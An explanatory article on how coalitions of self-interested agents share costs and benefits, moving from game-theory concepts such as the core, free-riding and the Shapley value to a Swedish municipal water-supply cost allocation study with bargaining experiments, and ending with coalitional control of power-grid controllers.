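# How coalitions of agents with their own goals and costs can reach a shared outcome

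## Shared outcomes, private costs and what a coalition is

A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate their actions. The agents may be people, firms, towns, states or computer programs. Each keeps its own goals and bears its own costs, while several of them share the result. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* (Ray, 2007) uses customs unions, cartels and environmental agreements between countries as opening examples. Most of the theory comes from cooperative game theory, the part of game theory in which players can make binding contracts. Computer scientists use the same theory for systems in which many programs act for different owners.

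Ray uses "coalition" only for agents who have willingly signed a binding agreement. The wider usage also includes groups that act together without a contract, and these groups have to hold together by other means.

A short formula describes how any member fares. Write *b* for the benefit that agent *i* draws from the shared outcome, *c* for its own cost (what it spends on its own action, before anyone pays it anything), and *t* for the payments it receives from other agents, with a minus sign if it pays. Its payoff is then

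*uᵢ = bᵢ − cᵢ + tᵢ*, where all the *t*'s together sum to zero.

The payments, which economists call side payments, sum to zero because whatever one agent receives, another pays. The group's total payoff is therefore total benefit minus total cost, and side payments change who gains from a plan but not this total. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, write payoffs in much the same way, as what a player gets from everybody's actions plus a transfer.

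Under this formula, the best plan for the group is the one with the largest total. But an agent that decides for itself weighs its full cost against only its own share of the benefit, so it may well refuse a part that the group would want it to play.

### Three farms and a ditch

Suppose three farms, A, B and C, share a drainage ditch. Only A can clear it, at a cost of 3, and a clear ditch is worth 2 to each farm. If A clears it unpaid, A ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, so A doesn't clear it and every farm gets 0. Clearing it would have gained the group 6 − 3 = 3.

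The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on gaps of this kind. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers them a separate reward for doing their share, even if they are all rational and agree on both the goal and the means. Before then, scholars had often assumed that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, calculates that a member who acts alone for the group collects a tenth of the benefit if there are ten identical members, and a millionth if there are a million. The entry also describes how farm organisations, notably in the United States, deal with this problem by deducting their dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay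 to farmers.

Small groups do better, though Olson expected them to put in less than the best level of effort and to rely on their largest member. In the ditch example, if A had more land and gained 4 from clear drainage, A would do the work unpaid for a profit of 1, and B and C would have no reason to contribute.

With the original numbers, a payment from B and C to A solves the problem. A needs at least 1 to cover its loss. B and C gain 2 each, so they can pay A any total from 1 to 4 without leaving anyone worse off, as long as neither pays more than 2.

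*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) works through a bargain with the same structure. A cattle-raiser's herd tramples $3 worth of a neighbour's crop, and the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage. The farmer's net gain from cultivating the land is only $2, so both do better if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave it uncultivated. The exact sum depends on how well each of them bargains, and it affects their incomes but not the use of the land. Coase found that the herd would be the same size if the cattle-raiser were not liable, because the farmer would then pay up to $3 to have a third steer removed. Keeping that steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, in damages or in the payment he turns down.

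Economists generalised this into the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing and the parties can make binding agreements, they will reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no possible gain unused. Coase explicitly assumed costless bargaining. His example also has only two parties, which matters a good deal.

Agents cannot always pay each other. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, in *Computational Coalition Formation*, give the example of researchers at different universities who write a paper together. Each may get credit towards promotion but cannot transfer it to a co-author. They also describe two agents choosing between two actions. The first action gives 5 to the first agent and 1 to the second, while the second action gives them 2 and 7. The agents disagree about which to choose unless the second can pay the first. Any payment between 3 and 6 makes both prefer the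 second action, which has the larger total.

### What each group of farms can secure

Whether a bargain will last depends on what the members could get without it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used the characteristic function, which assigns to every possible coalition the total value it can secure. The function for the ditch is shown below.

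| Coalition | What its members can do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any farm alone | Leave the ditch as it is | 0 |
| B and C | Nothing, since only A can clear it | 0 |
| A and B | Clear the ditch: 2 + 2 − 3 | 1 |
| A and C | Clear the ditch: 2 + 2 − 3 | 1 |
| A, B and C | Clear the ditch: 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 | 3 |

The last row is the grand coalition, which contains everyone. Its members have 3 to divide, and they will accept a division only if it meets certain conditions. One is individual rationality, which requires that no member does worse in the coalition than alone. Here, that means no farm ends below 0.

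The core is a stricter condition, met only by divisions under which no subgroup of any size could do better by leaving together. Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley later gave it its modern form. In the ditch example, A and B must together receive at least 1, and so must A and C.

In the equal split (1, 1, 1), B and C each pay A 1. Every pair of farms then holds 2, and no pair could make more than 1 by itself, so the split is in the core. The core also contains (3, 0, 0), where B and C hand over everything they gain, and (0, 1.5, 1.5), where A only recovers its loss. It excludes (0, 3, 0), where C pays A and B 1 each. That division is individually rational because no farm ends up below 0, but A and C together hold 0 and could make 1 without B. Choosing one division from the many in the core is a separate problem, and a practical one for Swedish municipalities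 dividing the cost of a joint water supply.

Some situations have no core. Elkind and colleagues describe three agents of whom any two can earn 1 together, while all three together also earn 1. However the three divide it, one of them gets at least a third, so the other two get at most two thirds between them and would do better to leave and earn 1 together. The farms do have a core, because any two of them can make so much less than all three.

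### When one farm leaves and the others carry on

The three farms therefore have no problem by the standard of the core. The weakness in this analysis is the value of 0 for B alone, which holds only if the ditch stays uncleared after B leaves.

If B leaves, A and C can still make 1 together by clearing it, and nothing if they don't, so they have good reason to go ahead. B's land then drains along with theirs, and B gains 2 without paying anything. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the cost to others. C can do the same, so keeping B and C in the coalition would take 2 each. That adds up to 4, before A gets anything, and there are only 3 to divide, so no side payments can keep all three in.

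The 0 in the table comes from a convention. Von Neumann and Morgenstern valued a coalition at what it can guarantee itself even if outsiders do their worst. Ray links the convention to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and which take up more than 400 of their book's 740 pages. Outsiders in such a game want to hurt the coalition, but A and C do not, since an uncleared ditch hurts them too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that the outsiders' desire to do harm was "by no means obvious", but defended the convention by pointing to its success in examples. Ray finds that unconvincing. He accepts characteristic functions where a coalition's payoff does not depend on what outsiders do, and otherwise replaces them with partition functions, which give a coalition a value for each way outsiders might group themselves. With a partition function, B alone is worth 2 if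 A and C stay together and 0 if they do not.

So a member that is thinking of leaving has to predict what the others will do. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, compare the most pessimistic and most optimistic predictions. Individual rationality, as economists usually apply it to public goods, assumes that an agent who stays out expects everyone else to stay out too, so that nobody provides the good. Their own condition, voluntary participation, assumes that the agent expects all the others to carry on. They studied schemes in which each agent pays a personal price that reflects how much it values the good. Such schemes always satisfy individual rationality, but they fail voluntary participation in many of the economies that Saijo and Yamato examined, and in more of them as the number of agents grows.

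Which expectation is right depends on what the others would want to do after someone leaves. If clearing the ditch costs 5 instead of 3, the three farms together still gain 1, but a pair would lose 1, so if B leaves, the work stops and B gets nothing. The higher cost makes the coalition more stable because the work now needs all three farms. Any total payment to A between 3 and 4 keeps them all in, provided neither B nor C pays more than 2.

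Ray finds the same mechanism in a cartel of three identical firms. If their joint monopoly profit is *D*/4, an equal share is *D*/12. A firm that leaves and competes against the other two, who still act as one, earns *D*/9, which is more than its share in the cartel. But the remaining two also earn *D*/9 between them, or *D*/18 each, and either could get *D*/16 by breaking away as well. Once they split up, the firm that left first also earns *D*/16, which is less than the *D*/12 it gave up, so a firm that anticipates the split stays in the cartel.

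The ditch example understates the harm free-riding can do. If C leaves while A and B do the work, the three farms still gain 3 in total and only the shares change. Where members can vary their effort, a departure also shrinks the outcome. Vohra and Ray analyse three countries that control pollution, each at its own cost, to the equal benefit of all three. If the countries are identical, each earns 3.464 when all cooperate. A country that leaves earns 3.495, because the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate, although they cut back their efforts. The gain from leaving is less than one per cent, but it is enough to break up the grand coalition, because all three countries can make the same threat and the coalition cannot pay them all enough to stay. One departure lowers the total from about 10.4 to about 9.3. The result does not depend on the countries being identical, and unlimited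 transfers do not prevent it.

In *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, Maskin (2016) tested whether skilful bargaining, such as signing up members one at a time, could get round this problem. In his game, players 1 and 2 can make 12 together, 1 and 3 can make 13, 2 and 3 can make 14, and all three can make 24. Anyone left outside a pair free-rides and gets 9.

Player 1 arrives first and tries to recruit the others. Player 2 will not join for less than 10, the amount 2 could keep after outbidding 1 for player 3. Player 3 then wants 9, the value of staying out. That would leave player 1 with only 5, so 1 does better to stay out and take 9. Players 2 and 3 form a pair, and the total is 23 instead of the 24 available to all three together. Maskin reaches a similar conclusion for the other five orders of arrival. He suspects that economists make so little use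 of cooperative theory partly because its leading concepts assume from the start that this grand coalition forms.

### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

An agreement is binding if an outside party enforces it, and self-enforcing if it holds only while each member wants to keep it. Theorists in the cooperative tradition mostly assume that agreements are binding without asking what makes them so. Ray makes the same assumption but mentions courts, social sanctions and the prospect of future dealings as possible reasons.

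Suppose farms B and C have each promised farm A 1 for clearing the ditch. If they pay in advance, A can keep the 2 without clearing it, instead of ending up with 1 after doing the work. If A clears the ditch first, B and C already have their drainage and can refuse to pay, which leaves A with −1. A contract that a court will enforce removes both temptations. Without a court, the farms have to rely on the threat of losing next year's cooperation. B may pay this year for fear that A will otherwise not clear the ditch again. That fear is reasonable only if A would really refuse, and by refusing, A and C would give up the 1 that they could make without B.

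A contract cannot make B sign it. Vohra and Ray allow binding agreements throughout, and two parties do reach an efficient agreement, but three may not. If A and B alone shared the ditch, they would reach one, because B could not refuse to sign and still expect the ditch to be cleared.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, used this to challenge the Coase theorem itself. They argued that if agreements are truly voluntary, agents first decide separately whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. In their model of a public good, the outcomes ranged from extremely wasteful to fully efficient, and the efficient outcome broke down with even very small transaction costs.

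The ditch example works similarly at its original cost of 3. Suppose A always takes part and the participants divide their gain equally. If C joins, B gets 1 by joining and 2 by staying out. If C stays out, B gets ½ by joining and 0 by staying out. B and C would each rather the other joined. If neither can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each joins with probability one third, and the ditch stays uncleared four times out of nine.

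Later work supports the objection but also limits it. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, modelled the negotiation of contracts and found efficient outcomes whenever there are two players. With more than two players and voluntary participation, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is inefficient in some situations. Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment, and groups fell short of full efficiency by less than the theory predicts. The theory predicts worse outcomes as groups grow, but the gap between prediction and behaviour was widest in the larger groups.

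A departure need not be final. In the pollution example, the two remaining countries could offer the third more than its free-rider's payoff to come back, and all three would gain. Ray points out that the third country must actually leave first, because until then it has no power to extract the extra payment. The scope for such deals depends on how hard it is to reverse a decision, which matters for environmental treaties that countries are free to leave.

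A could also try to prevent free-riding by announcing that it will clear the ditch only if both B and C pay. If everyone believes this, B gains nothing by refusing, and both neighbours sign. But if B refuses anyway, A and C have 1 to gain by going back on the announcement. B knows this, so A needs some way to bind itself to what it announced. Dixit and Olson's remedy was a form of coercion.

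## Swedish municipalities dividing the cost of a joint water supply

A town that stays out of a joint waterworks gets no water from it and has to build its own supply. It therefore cannot free-ride the way a farm can when it refuses to pay for a shared ditch but still gets its land drained. Free-riding broke up the grand coalition in the ditch and pollution examples. Here, what a group of towns would pay without the rest depends only on its own wells, lakes and pipes, so the core is a fair test of whether the coalition will hold. The difficulty is choosing among the cost divisions in the core, or deciding what to do when the core is empty.

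The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation founded in 1933, built dams that served navigation, flood control and electricity generation, and it had to decide how much of each dam's cost to charge to each purpose. In a 1942 study of the Authority, J. S. Ransmeier required that no participant or group of participants pay more than it would pay on its own. Those requirements define the core, and Ransmeier published them two years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, applied these conditions to municipalities in Skåne, in the far south of Sweden.

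### Three towns and the limits on their shares

Young and colleagues begin with three invented towns in a row, A, B and C. The stand-alone cost of a town or group of towns is the least it would pay to get the same water without the other towns.

| Towns supplied | Stand-alone cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| A | 6.5 |
| B | 4.2 |
| C | 1.5 |
| A and B | 10.3 |
| B and C | 5.3 |
| A and C (two separate plants, since B lies between them) | 8.0 |
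| A, B and C | 10.6 |

The three towns would pay 12.2 in total separately and 10.6 for one joint plant, a saving of 1.6. Town A would pay more in the joint plant than alone if the towns split the 10.6 by population or by water use. Alone it would pay 6.5. With two thirds of the people, it would pay 7.07 under a split by population, and it would pay 7.42 under a split by water use. Neither rule takes into account what each town could do without the others.

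No town will pay more than its stand-alone cost, and the pairs' costs in the table determine the least each must pay. A and B can supply themselves for 10.3, so they would do better to leave unless C pays at least 10.6 − 10.3 = 0.3. Similarly, B must pay at least 10.6 − 8.0 = 2.6, and A at least 10.6 − 5.3 = 5.3. The core therefore contains every division of 10.6 in which A pays between 5.3 and 6.5, B between 2.6 and 4.2, and C between 0.3 and 1.5.

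Each minimum is also the extra cost of adding that town to a plant for the other two, which engineers call its separable or marginal cost. The other two would be subsidising a town that paid less. Young and colleagues point out that when the shares must cover the whole cost, requiring that no group pay more than its stand-alone cost is equivalent to requiring that every group pay at least the cost it adds. The second requirement is based on fairness, and it applies even where a government forces the towns to cooperate.

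### Three methods for choosing one division

US agencies have used the separable costs-remaining benefits method since at least the 1950s, for multipurpose reservoirs of the kind the Tennessee Valley Authority built. It first charges each town its separable cost. In the example these are 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3, which add up to 8.2 and leave 2.4 of the bill unpaid. It then works out each town's remaining benefit, meaning the most the town would be willing to pay less the separable cost it has already been charged. A town will pay no more than its stand-alone cost, or the value it puts on the water if that is lower. Using stand-alone costs, the remaining benefits are 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.2 for C, or 4.0 in all. Finally, the method divides the unpaid 2.4 in proportion to these figures, so each town pays 60 per cent of its remaining benefit. A's share is 5.3 + 0.72 = 6.02, B's is 3.56 and C's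 is 1.02. In symbols, with *s* for separable cost and *r* for remaining benefit, town *i* pays

*yᵢ = sᵢ + (rᵢ / Σr) × (c(N) − Σs)*,

where *c(N)* is the cost of supplying everyone.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley derived in 1953 from a set of postulates about how a division should behave, takes a different route. Imagine that the towns sign up one at a time and that each pays whatever it adds to the cost at that moment. B pays 4.2 if it signs first, 3.8 if one other town has signed before it, and 2.6 if it signs last. Since B is equally likely to come first, second or last, its average payment is 3.53. The same calculation gives 6.03 for A and 1.03 for C. For *n* members the general formula is

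*yᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]*,

where the sum runs over every group *S* that contains *i*, and *s* now stands for the number of members in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all signing orders in which *i* completes exactly that group.

For every group short of the whole, the gain from staying in the joint scheme is the group's stand-alone cost minus what its members pay in the scheme. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest of these gains, that of the group most tempted to leave, as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on until only one division remains. The three towns have 1.6 to share, so at least one of them must gain 0.53 or less. If all three gain 0.53, A pays 5.97, B pays 3.67 and C pays 0.97. Each pair then gains more than 0.53 (A and B together gain 0.67, for example), so no other division raises the smallest gain.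 Because it makes the smallest gain as large as possible, the nucleolus always lies in the core if there is one.

The three methods differ by at most about 0.13, and all three divisions are in the core. The separable costs division had to be in the core, because with three towns each town's minimum and maximum describe the whole core, and the method keeps every town between them. With four or more members, groups of intermediate size add further limits, which the method does not account for.

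### The six groups in Skåne

Some municipalities in western Skåne realised in the 1940s that local sources might not meet future demand, and several of them formed a company, Sydvatten, to plan the region's supply. Young and colleagues worked out what it would have cost to meet the extra demand that forecasters in 1970 expected by 1980. They covered 18 municipalities, which could form 262,143 different groupings. To make the task manageable they combined the municipalities into six groups, following existing pipelines, geography and past associations, and treated each group as a single actor:

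- A is Ängelholm and four neighbours in the north.
- H is Helsingborg, Landskrona, Eslöv and Svalöv.
- K is Kävlinge and Lomma.
- L is the university town of Lund.
- M is Malmö, the largest city, with Burlöv and Staffanstorp.
- T is Trelleborg, Vellinge and Svedala in the south.

Six groups can form only 63 coalitions. For each coalition, the researchers estimated the cheapest mix of pipes, pumps, electricity and treatment. They left out the pipes inside each municipality, since every municipality would need those in any case.

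H and M owned the systems that drew on the region's two main lakes. H's system had more spare capacity, so H had more to offer a partner. Lund was close to both lakes but owned neither system, and it would have had the highest cost per cubic metre on its own. The six would have paid a total of 108.61 million crowns separately and 83.82 million together.

| Million crowns | Stand-alone cost | Separable cost | By population | By water demand | Separable costs-remaining benefits | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
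|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.95 | 17.36 | 10.13 | 13.07 | 19.54 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
| H | 17.08 | 9.85 | 21.00 | 16.01 | 13.28 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| K | 10.91 | 0.82 | 3.19 | 7.30 | 5.62 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
| L | 15.88 | 6.40 | 8.22 | 6.87 | 10.90 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| M | 20.81 | 12.89 | 34.22 | 28.48 | 16.66 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| T | 21.98 | 14.06 | 7.07 | 12.08 | 17.82 | 19.18 | 19.49 |

Both proportional rules fail. If the cost were divided by population, M would pay 34.22 for water it could get alone for 20.81, and H would also lose by joining. A and T, which are far from the lakes and expensive to reach, would pay less than it costs to connect them.

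Under the other three methods, each group pays less than it would alone, so only coalitions of two or more groups could pay more than their stand-alone cost. Of the 62 coalitions that leave out at least one group, three would do so under at least one method.

| Coalition | Stand-alone cost | Separable costs-remaining benefits | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K and L | 27.26 | **29.80** | **27.69** | 25.67 |
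| A, H and L | 43.22 | **43.72** | 41.09 | 41.02 |
| A, H, K and L | 48.95 | **49.34** | 47.70 | 46.02 |

The separable costs method charges H, K and L 2.54 million more than they would pay to build a system for themselves, so they could do that and stop subsidising the others. This happens because the method uses only the cost of adding one group at a time. Adding M when T is already connected costs 12.89 million, and adding T when M is connected costs 14.06 million, but adding both to the other four costs 34.87 million. The Shapley value overcharges H, K and L by only 0.43 million, which may be too little for anyone to act on.

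Under the nucleolus, no group of municipalities pays more than it would for its own supply. The groups that save least are A alone, H with K and L, and M with T. Supplying these three groups separately would cost 88.62 million, 4.80 million more than the joint scheme, and the nucleolus splits that saving equally, so each group saves 1.60 million. Because the three groups together include every municipality, one group can save more only if another saves less.

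### When no division is stable

Young and colleagues also give an example in which the core is empty. Seven users save money by joining together, and the saving depends only on how many join. Three users save 15, four save 33, five save 48, six save 58 and all seven save 63. No split into smaller groups saves as much as 63. But if the seven share the saving equally, each gets 9, so any five get 45 in total and could save 48 by leaving. If they share it unequally, the five with the smallest shares get less than 45 in total, so they gain even more by leaving.

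Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently found the general condition for a core to exist. Imagine that members split their time among several coalitions, and that a coalition earns in proportion to the time all its members spend in it together. The core is non-empty exactly when no such part-time arrangement would earn more in total than the grand coalition earns full time. In symbols, give each coalition *S* short of the whole a weight *λ(S)* of zero or more, so that for every member the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. A core exists if and only if

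*Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)*

for every such set of weights, where *v(S)* is what coalition *S* can save and *v(N)* is what everyone can save together. For costs the inequality turns round, and the weighted stand-alone costs must come to at least the cost of the whole scheme.

In the seven-user example, there are seven groups of six, and each gets a weight of one sixth. Each user belongs to six of these groups, so the weights add up to 1 for every user. The part-time total is 7 × 58 / 6 = 67.67, which is more than 63, so the core is empty.

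The same calculation gives the cost of stability, which is the smallest outside subsidy, paid only if all seven users stay together, that makes a stable division possible. Any six users must receive at least 58 between them, so the seven need an average of 9.67 each, or 67.67 in all. The subsidy is therefore 67.67 − 63, or about 4.7. With it, each user could receive 9.67, and no smaller group could do better on its own. If only the groups of five had to be satisfied, a subsidy of 4.2 would be enough.

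An overrun could have emptied the core in Skåne too. Suppose the joint scheme costs 4 million more than planned, or 87.82 million, while the alternatives cost the same as before. The joint scheme is still the cheapest plan, since the best way of splitting up costs 88.36 million. But A now has to pay at least 87.82 − 66.46 = 21.36 million, because the other five can supply themselves for 66.46 million and will leave if they have to pay more. By the same reasoning, H has to pay at least 13.85 million and L at least 10.40 million. Together the three would have to pay at least 45.61 million, but they can supply themselves for 43.22 million.

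The Bondareva–Shapley condition gives the price above which no division is stable. The calculation puts a weight of one third on each of four coalitions: everyone but A, everyone but H, everyone but L, and A with H and L. Each of the six groups belongs to three of these coalitions. The coalitions' weighted costs add up to 87.02 million crowns, which is the highest price that allows a stable division. After the overrun, the cost of stability is 0.80 million crowns, a fifth of the overrun.

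### Who pays when the bill rises

Partners usually agree on a method for dividing the cost before they build, and learn the final total afterwards. Young and colleagues therefore ask that a method be monotonic, meaning that nobody pays less when the total rises. The nucleolus fails this test on the Skåne figures. When the total rises from 83.82 to 87.82 million, K's share falls from 5.00 to 4.51 million, while every other group pays more.

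The limits on H, K and L explain this odd result. A higher total raises the least that H and L can pay without giving the other groups a reason to drop them, and the nucleolus charges each of them 1.19 million more. But H, K and L can still leave together for 27.26 million, which limits how much their combined bill can rise, so the nucleolus lowers K's share. The separable costs method also lowers K's payment, by 0.16 million.

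The Shapley value passes the test because it divides any change in the total equally, so each group would pay 0.67 million more. Young and colleagues doubt that this is fair when the groups have such different stakes in the scheme. They prefer a variant, the proportional nucleolus, which measures each coalition's gain relative to what it could save alone. It spreads an overrun in proportion to the members' savings, is monotonic, and lies in the core whenever there is one.

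It can also be severe. In the three-town example, it gives the whole saving of 1.6 to B, the town in the middle, and leaves A and C paying what they would pay alone. Young and colleagues justify this by B's veto, since A and C can save nothing without B. But B also needs at least one of them to save anything. Young and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting, although the widely used separable costs method may be one of the worst.

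### Planners, students and scientists bargain over the same costs

Ingolf Stahl worked with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where Young's team did its study. He wanted to know whether people would choose any of these divisions for themselves, so from November 1979 he ran experiments in which six players bargained over the Skåne cost table. Each player was assigned one group by lot and could see what every possible coalition would cost. Players who reached an agreement registered it with the game leader, and it took effect if nobody left for another coalition within ten minutes (fifteen in later games). Anyone left out of a coalition paid their group's stand-alone cost.

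*A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Stahl, 1980) describes the first game, played by six Swedish planners, most of them from Skåne. They received their stand-alone costs in cash, at one crown per million, and could keep what they saved. M and T formed a coalition after three minutes, and H, K and L formed another after eight. Bargaining then stalled. Adding A to H, K and L would have saved only 0.26 million, and one player remarked that a larger group is always troublesome and needs a substantial gain to justify it. Merging all three blocs would have saved 4.80 million, but merging only two would have saved little, and the game ended with A on its own.

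After talking to the players, Stahl estimated how they would have divided the full cost with more time. In that estimate H pays 9.70 million, just below the 9.85 million it adds to the scheme's cost, so the division falls outside the core. The shortfall of 0.15 million is not much larger than the 0.10 million margin of error he allowed on each share. Italian regional planners, who played in Florence in April 1980, did reach a six-way agreement. They charged H 9.55 million, so the other five could have saved 0.30 million by dropping it.

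Stahl (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*, then ran the game with two tables of Swedish doctoral students, offering a bottle of Bulgarian brandy to the most skilful player instead of cash for everyone. Both agreements broke the limits by wider margins. At the first table, H and L agreed to pay 26.02 million between them, although they could have supplied themselves for 25.00 million. Short of time, the players had divided the final savings in proportion to water demand, which gave the largest discount to the heaviest user. M's representative had argued for this division and won the prize. At the second table, H, K and L knowingly paid 1.28 million more than they would have paid by themselves, so that the region would get its cheapest system.

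For the next three games in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*, Stahl (1981) recruited scientists from a summer programme at the institute and gave them an hour's lecture on the methods beforehand. At two of the three tables, each player also received a one-page consultant's report arguing for a method that favoured that player's group. Stahl gave players different advice because he feared they would adopt a single recommendation simply because it came from the experimenter. The third table received no reports but had to agree on two divisions, one for a total of 83.82 million and one for 87.82 million. At the lower total, all three tables agreed on divisions in the core, one of them exactly on its edge. At the higher total, which only the third table had to divide, the core was empty.

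| Players | Reward | Division of the 83.82 million |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish planners | Cash in proportion to savings | No full agreement; Stahl's estimate lies outside the core |
| Italian planners | Cash in proportion to savings | Outside |
| Doctoral students, first table | One prize | Outside |
| Doctoral students, second table | One prize | Outside |
| Briefed scientists, first table | Cash in proportion to savings | Inside |
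| Briefed scientists, second table | One prize | On the edge of the core |
| Briefed scientists, third table | Cash in proportion to savings | Inside |
| Polish scientists and doctoral students | One prize | Inside |
| Polish planners | One prize | Outside, by 0.20 |

The consultants' reports seem to have made no difference, since the players glanced at them once and never cited them. Stahl thought that the players might have picked up the simplest idea in the lecture, that each group should pay at least the cost it adds. Anyone can check that with one subtraction, whereas checking every subgroup is laborious. He suggested giving negotiators a list of the least and the most that each party should pay.

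The evidence for this is weak. There were only seven games, most conditions were tested in just one, and the scientists had more training in quantitative methods than the students. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources* (Stahl, Wasniowski and Assa, 1981) reports six games, four in Bulgaria and two in Poland, and the Polish games weaken the case further. The Polish scientists had only a brief introduction to the game, yet they reached a division in the core within 37 minutes, faster than any other group. The Polish planners' division fell outside the core only because M and T together paid 0.20 million too much. The planners' reported shares also add up to 0.20 million more than the bill, so the breach may just be an error in the figures.

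The players' bargaining was more consistent than the outcomes they reached. In the first seven games they began with small coalitions and worked upwards, typically treating the costs already agreed as settled and arguing only about the new savings. This resembles the signing-up process behind the Shapley value, which was among the better predictors of the outcomes even though it lies outside the core. For the scientists' games, though, the division that Stahl had estimated for the Swedish planners was usually a better predictor than any formula. Sharing by population was the worst predictor by a wide margin.

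### The rule the municipalities used

The Skåne municipalities nevertheless chose to divide their water company's costs by population, and they were still using this rule when Young and colleagues published their study in 1982. The researchers did not find this surprising, because population figures are much harder to dispute than the cost estimates that the game-theoretic methods require for every coalition. For a long-term investment, such estimates are uncertain and open to dispute.

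The cost table cannot show how much Malmö lost by this, because it covers only extensions to the existing pipelines over a single decade. The company's main project was an 80-kilometre tunnel from Lake Bolmen, outside the region, which would not deliver water until the late 1980s. The tunnel could cover its costs only if more municipalities joined, and whether they joined depended on what they would be charged. By 1982 its costs had risen far above the forecasts, demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected, and local sources looked more plentiful. Going alone had become more attractive, and the population rule had come into question.

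## Power-grid controllers that join and leave coalitions

The municipalities in Skåne had to divide the cost of one scheme meant to last for decades, and researchers calculated in advance what every coalition would pay. Automatic controllers on a power grid face a similar problem repeatedly while the grid is running. Their costs change whenever demand changes, and no controller has the costs for every coalition. In coalitional control, separate controllers each minimise their own cost over part of a physically linked system, and some of them merge temporarily when joint control lowers their costs. *Coalitional control for self-organizing agents* (Fele, Debada and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of this kind and tests it on a simulated grid.

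The method builds on model predictive control, in which a controller uses a mathematical model to predict the next few steps and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. It carries out only the first action, then measures the system again and repeats the calculation.

### How two groups decide to merge

Each controller has a model and measurements of its own area. Its cost rises with the square of how far the area is from its targets and with the square of the control effort. Neighbouring areas also affect its area, but the controller has no forecast of what they will do, so it treats their influence as an unknown disturbance.

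Controllers in a coalition share their measurements and choose all their actions together to minimise a joint cost. They can then predict the effects that members have on each other, though not the effects of outsiders. Coordination also takes communication and computing, so the cost of a coalition *C* has two parts:

*v(C) = predicted control cost + cooperation cost*,

where the cooperation cost rises with the number of members.

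At set times, pairs of groups that physically affect each other test whether to merge. They first solve the joint problem, which gives the cost of merging. The cost of staying separate is harder to calculate, because each group's best plan depends on the other's. The groups therefore exchange plans, revise their own in response, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. They merge if

*v(1 ∪ 2) < v(1) + v(2)*.

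In the ditch example, the value of farm B alone depended on what A and C would do after B left. The controllers calculate what the other group would do after a split, assuming that it stays together and does what is best for itself.

### When joint control costs one member more

The merger test compares only total costs. Fele and colleagues' central point is that joint control can lower the total while raising one member's cost, for example because its generator has to work harder to steady a neighbour. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

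| | Controller A | Controller B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Joint control, before payments | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Joint control, saving split equally | 7 | 17 | 24 |

Joint control saves 6, so the pair passes the test. But A's cost rises from 10 to 12, which violates individual rationality, and A will join only if B compensates it. Any side payment between 2 and 8 leaves neither worse off. If they split the saving equally, B pays A 5 and each ends up 3 better off than alone. In general, an equal split charges group *i*

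*πᵢ = v(i) − ½ [v(1) + v(2) − v(1 ∪ 2)]*,

which for two players is also the Shapley value.

A larger coalition must also keep its subgroups from leaving. The method first assigns every member an equal share of the total cost, then checks subgroups picked at random. If a subgroup's combined share exceeds its stand-alone cost, the method lowers the share to that cost and divides the difference equally among the other members. In the example, A and B would start at 12 each, then A's share would fall to 10 and B's would rise to 14. Neither could do better by leaving, but B would keep the whole saving, so the procedure ensures that A doesn't lose by joining but doesn't guarantee that it gains.

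If the core is not empty, such a correction never moves the division further from it, and the controllers never need to calculate the cost of every subgroup. If the core is empty, the corrections move the division towards those that minimize the largest overcharge.

Whether a core exists depends on how savings grow with coalition size. Fele and colleagues consider the case where a coalition's saving, as a percentage of its members' separate costs, depends only on its size. They prove that a core exists if this percentage at least doubles with each added member, so if a pair saves 5 per cent, five members would have to save at least 40. A core also exists under the much weaker condition that the percentage never falls as the coalition grows. Each member can then bear the same percentage of its stand-alone cost, and no subgroup could save a larger percentage by itself. Even this condition can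 fail if cooperation costs rise steeply with size.

### When a coalition splits

A saving that justified a merger may disappear when demand changes. At each bargaining time, the members of a coalition therefore use current measurements to compare their joint and separate costs again, and two parts split if their separate costs now total less than their joint cost. Both sides must agree to merge, but either can leave on its own. Between bargaining times, each member bears a fixed percentage of the coalition's actual cost, so an unexpected rise increases every member's cost in proportion.

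The grid itself must also stay stable while the controllers regroup, which here means that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations. Fele and colleagues assume that the links between areas are weak enough for this. They also require a minimum time between regroupings, because rapid switching can destabilise a system that is stable under each grouping on its own.

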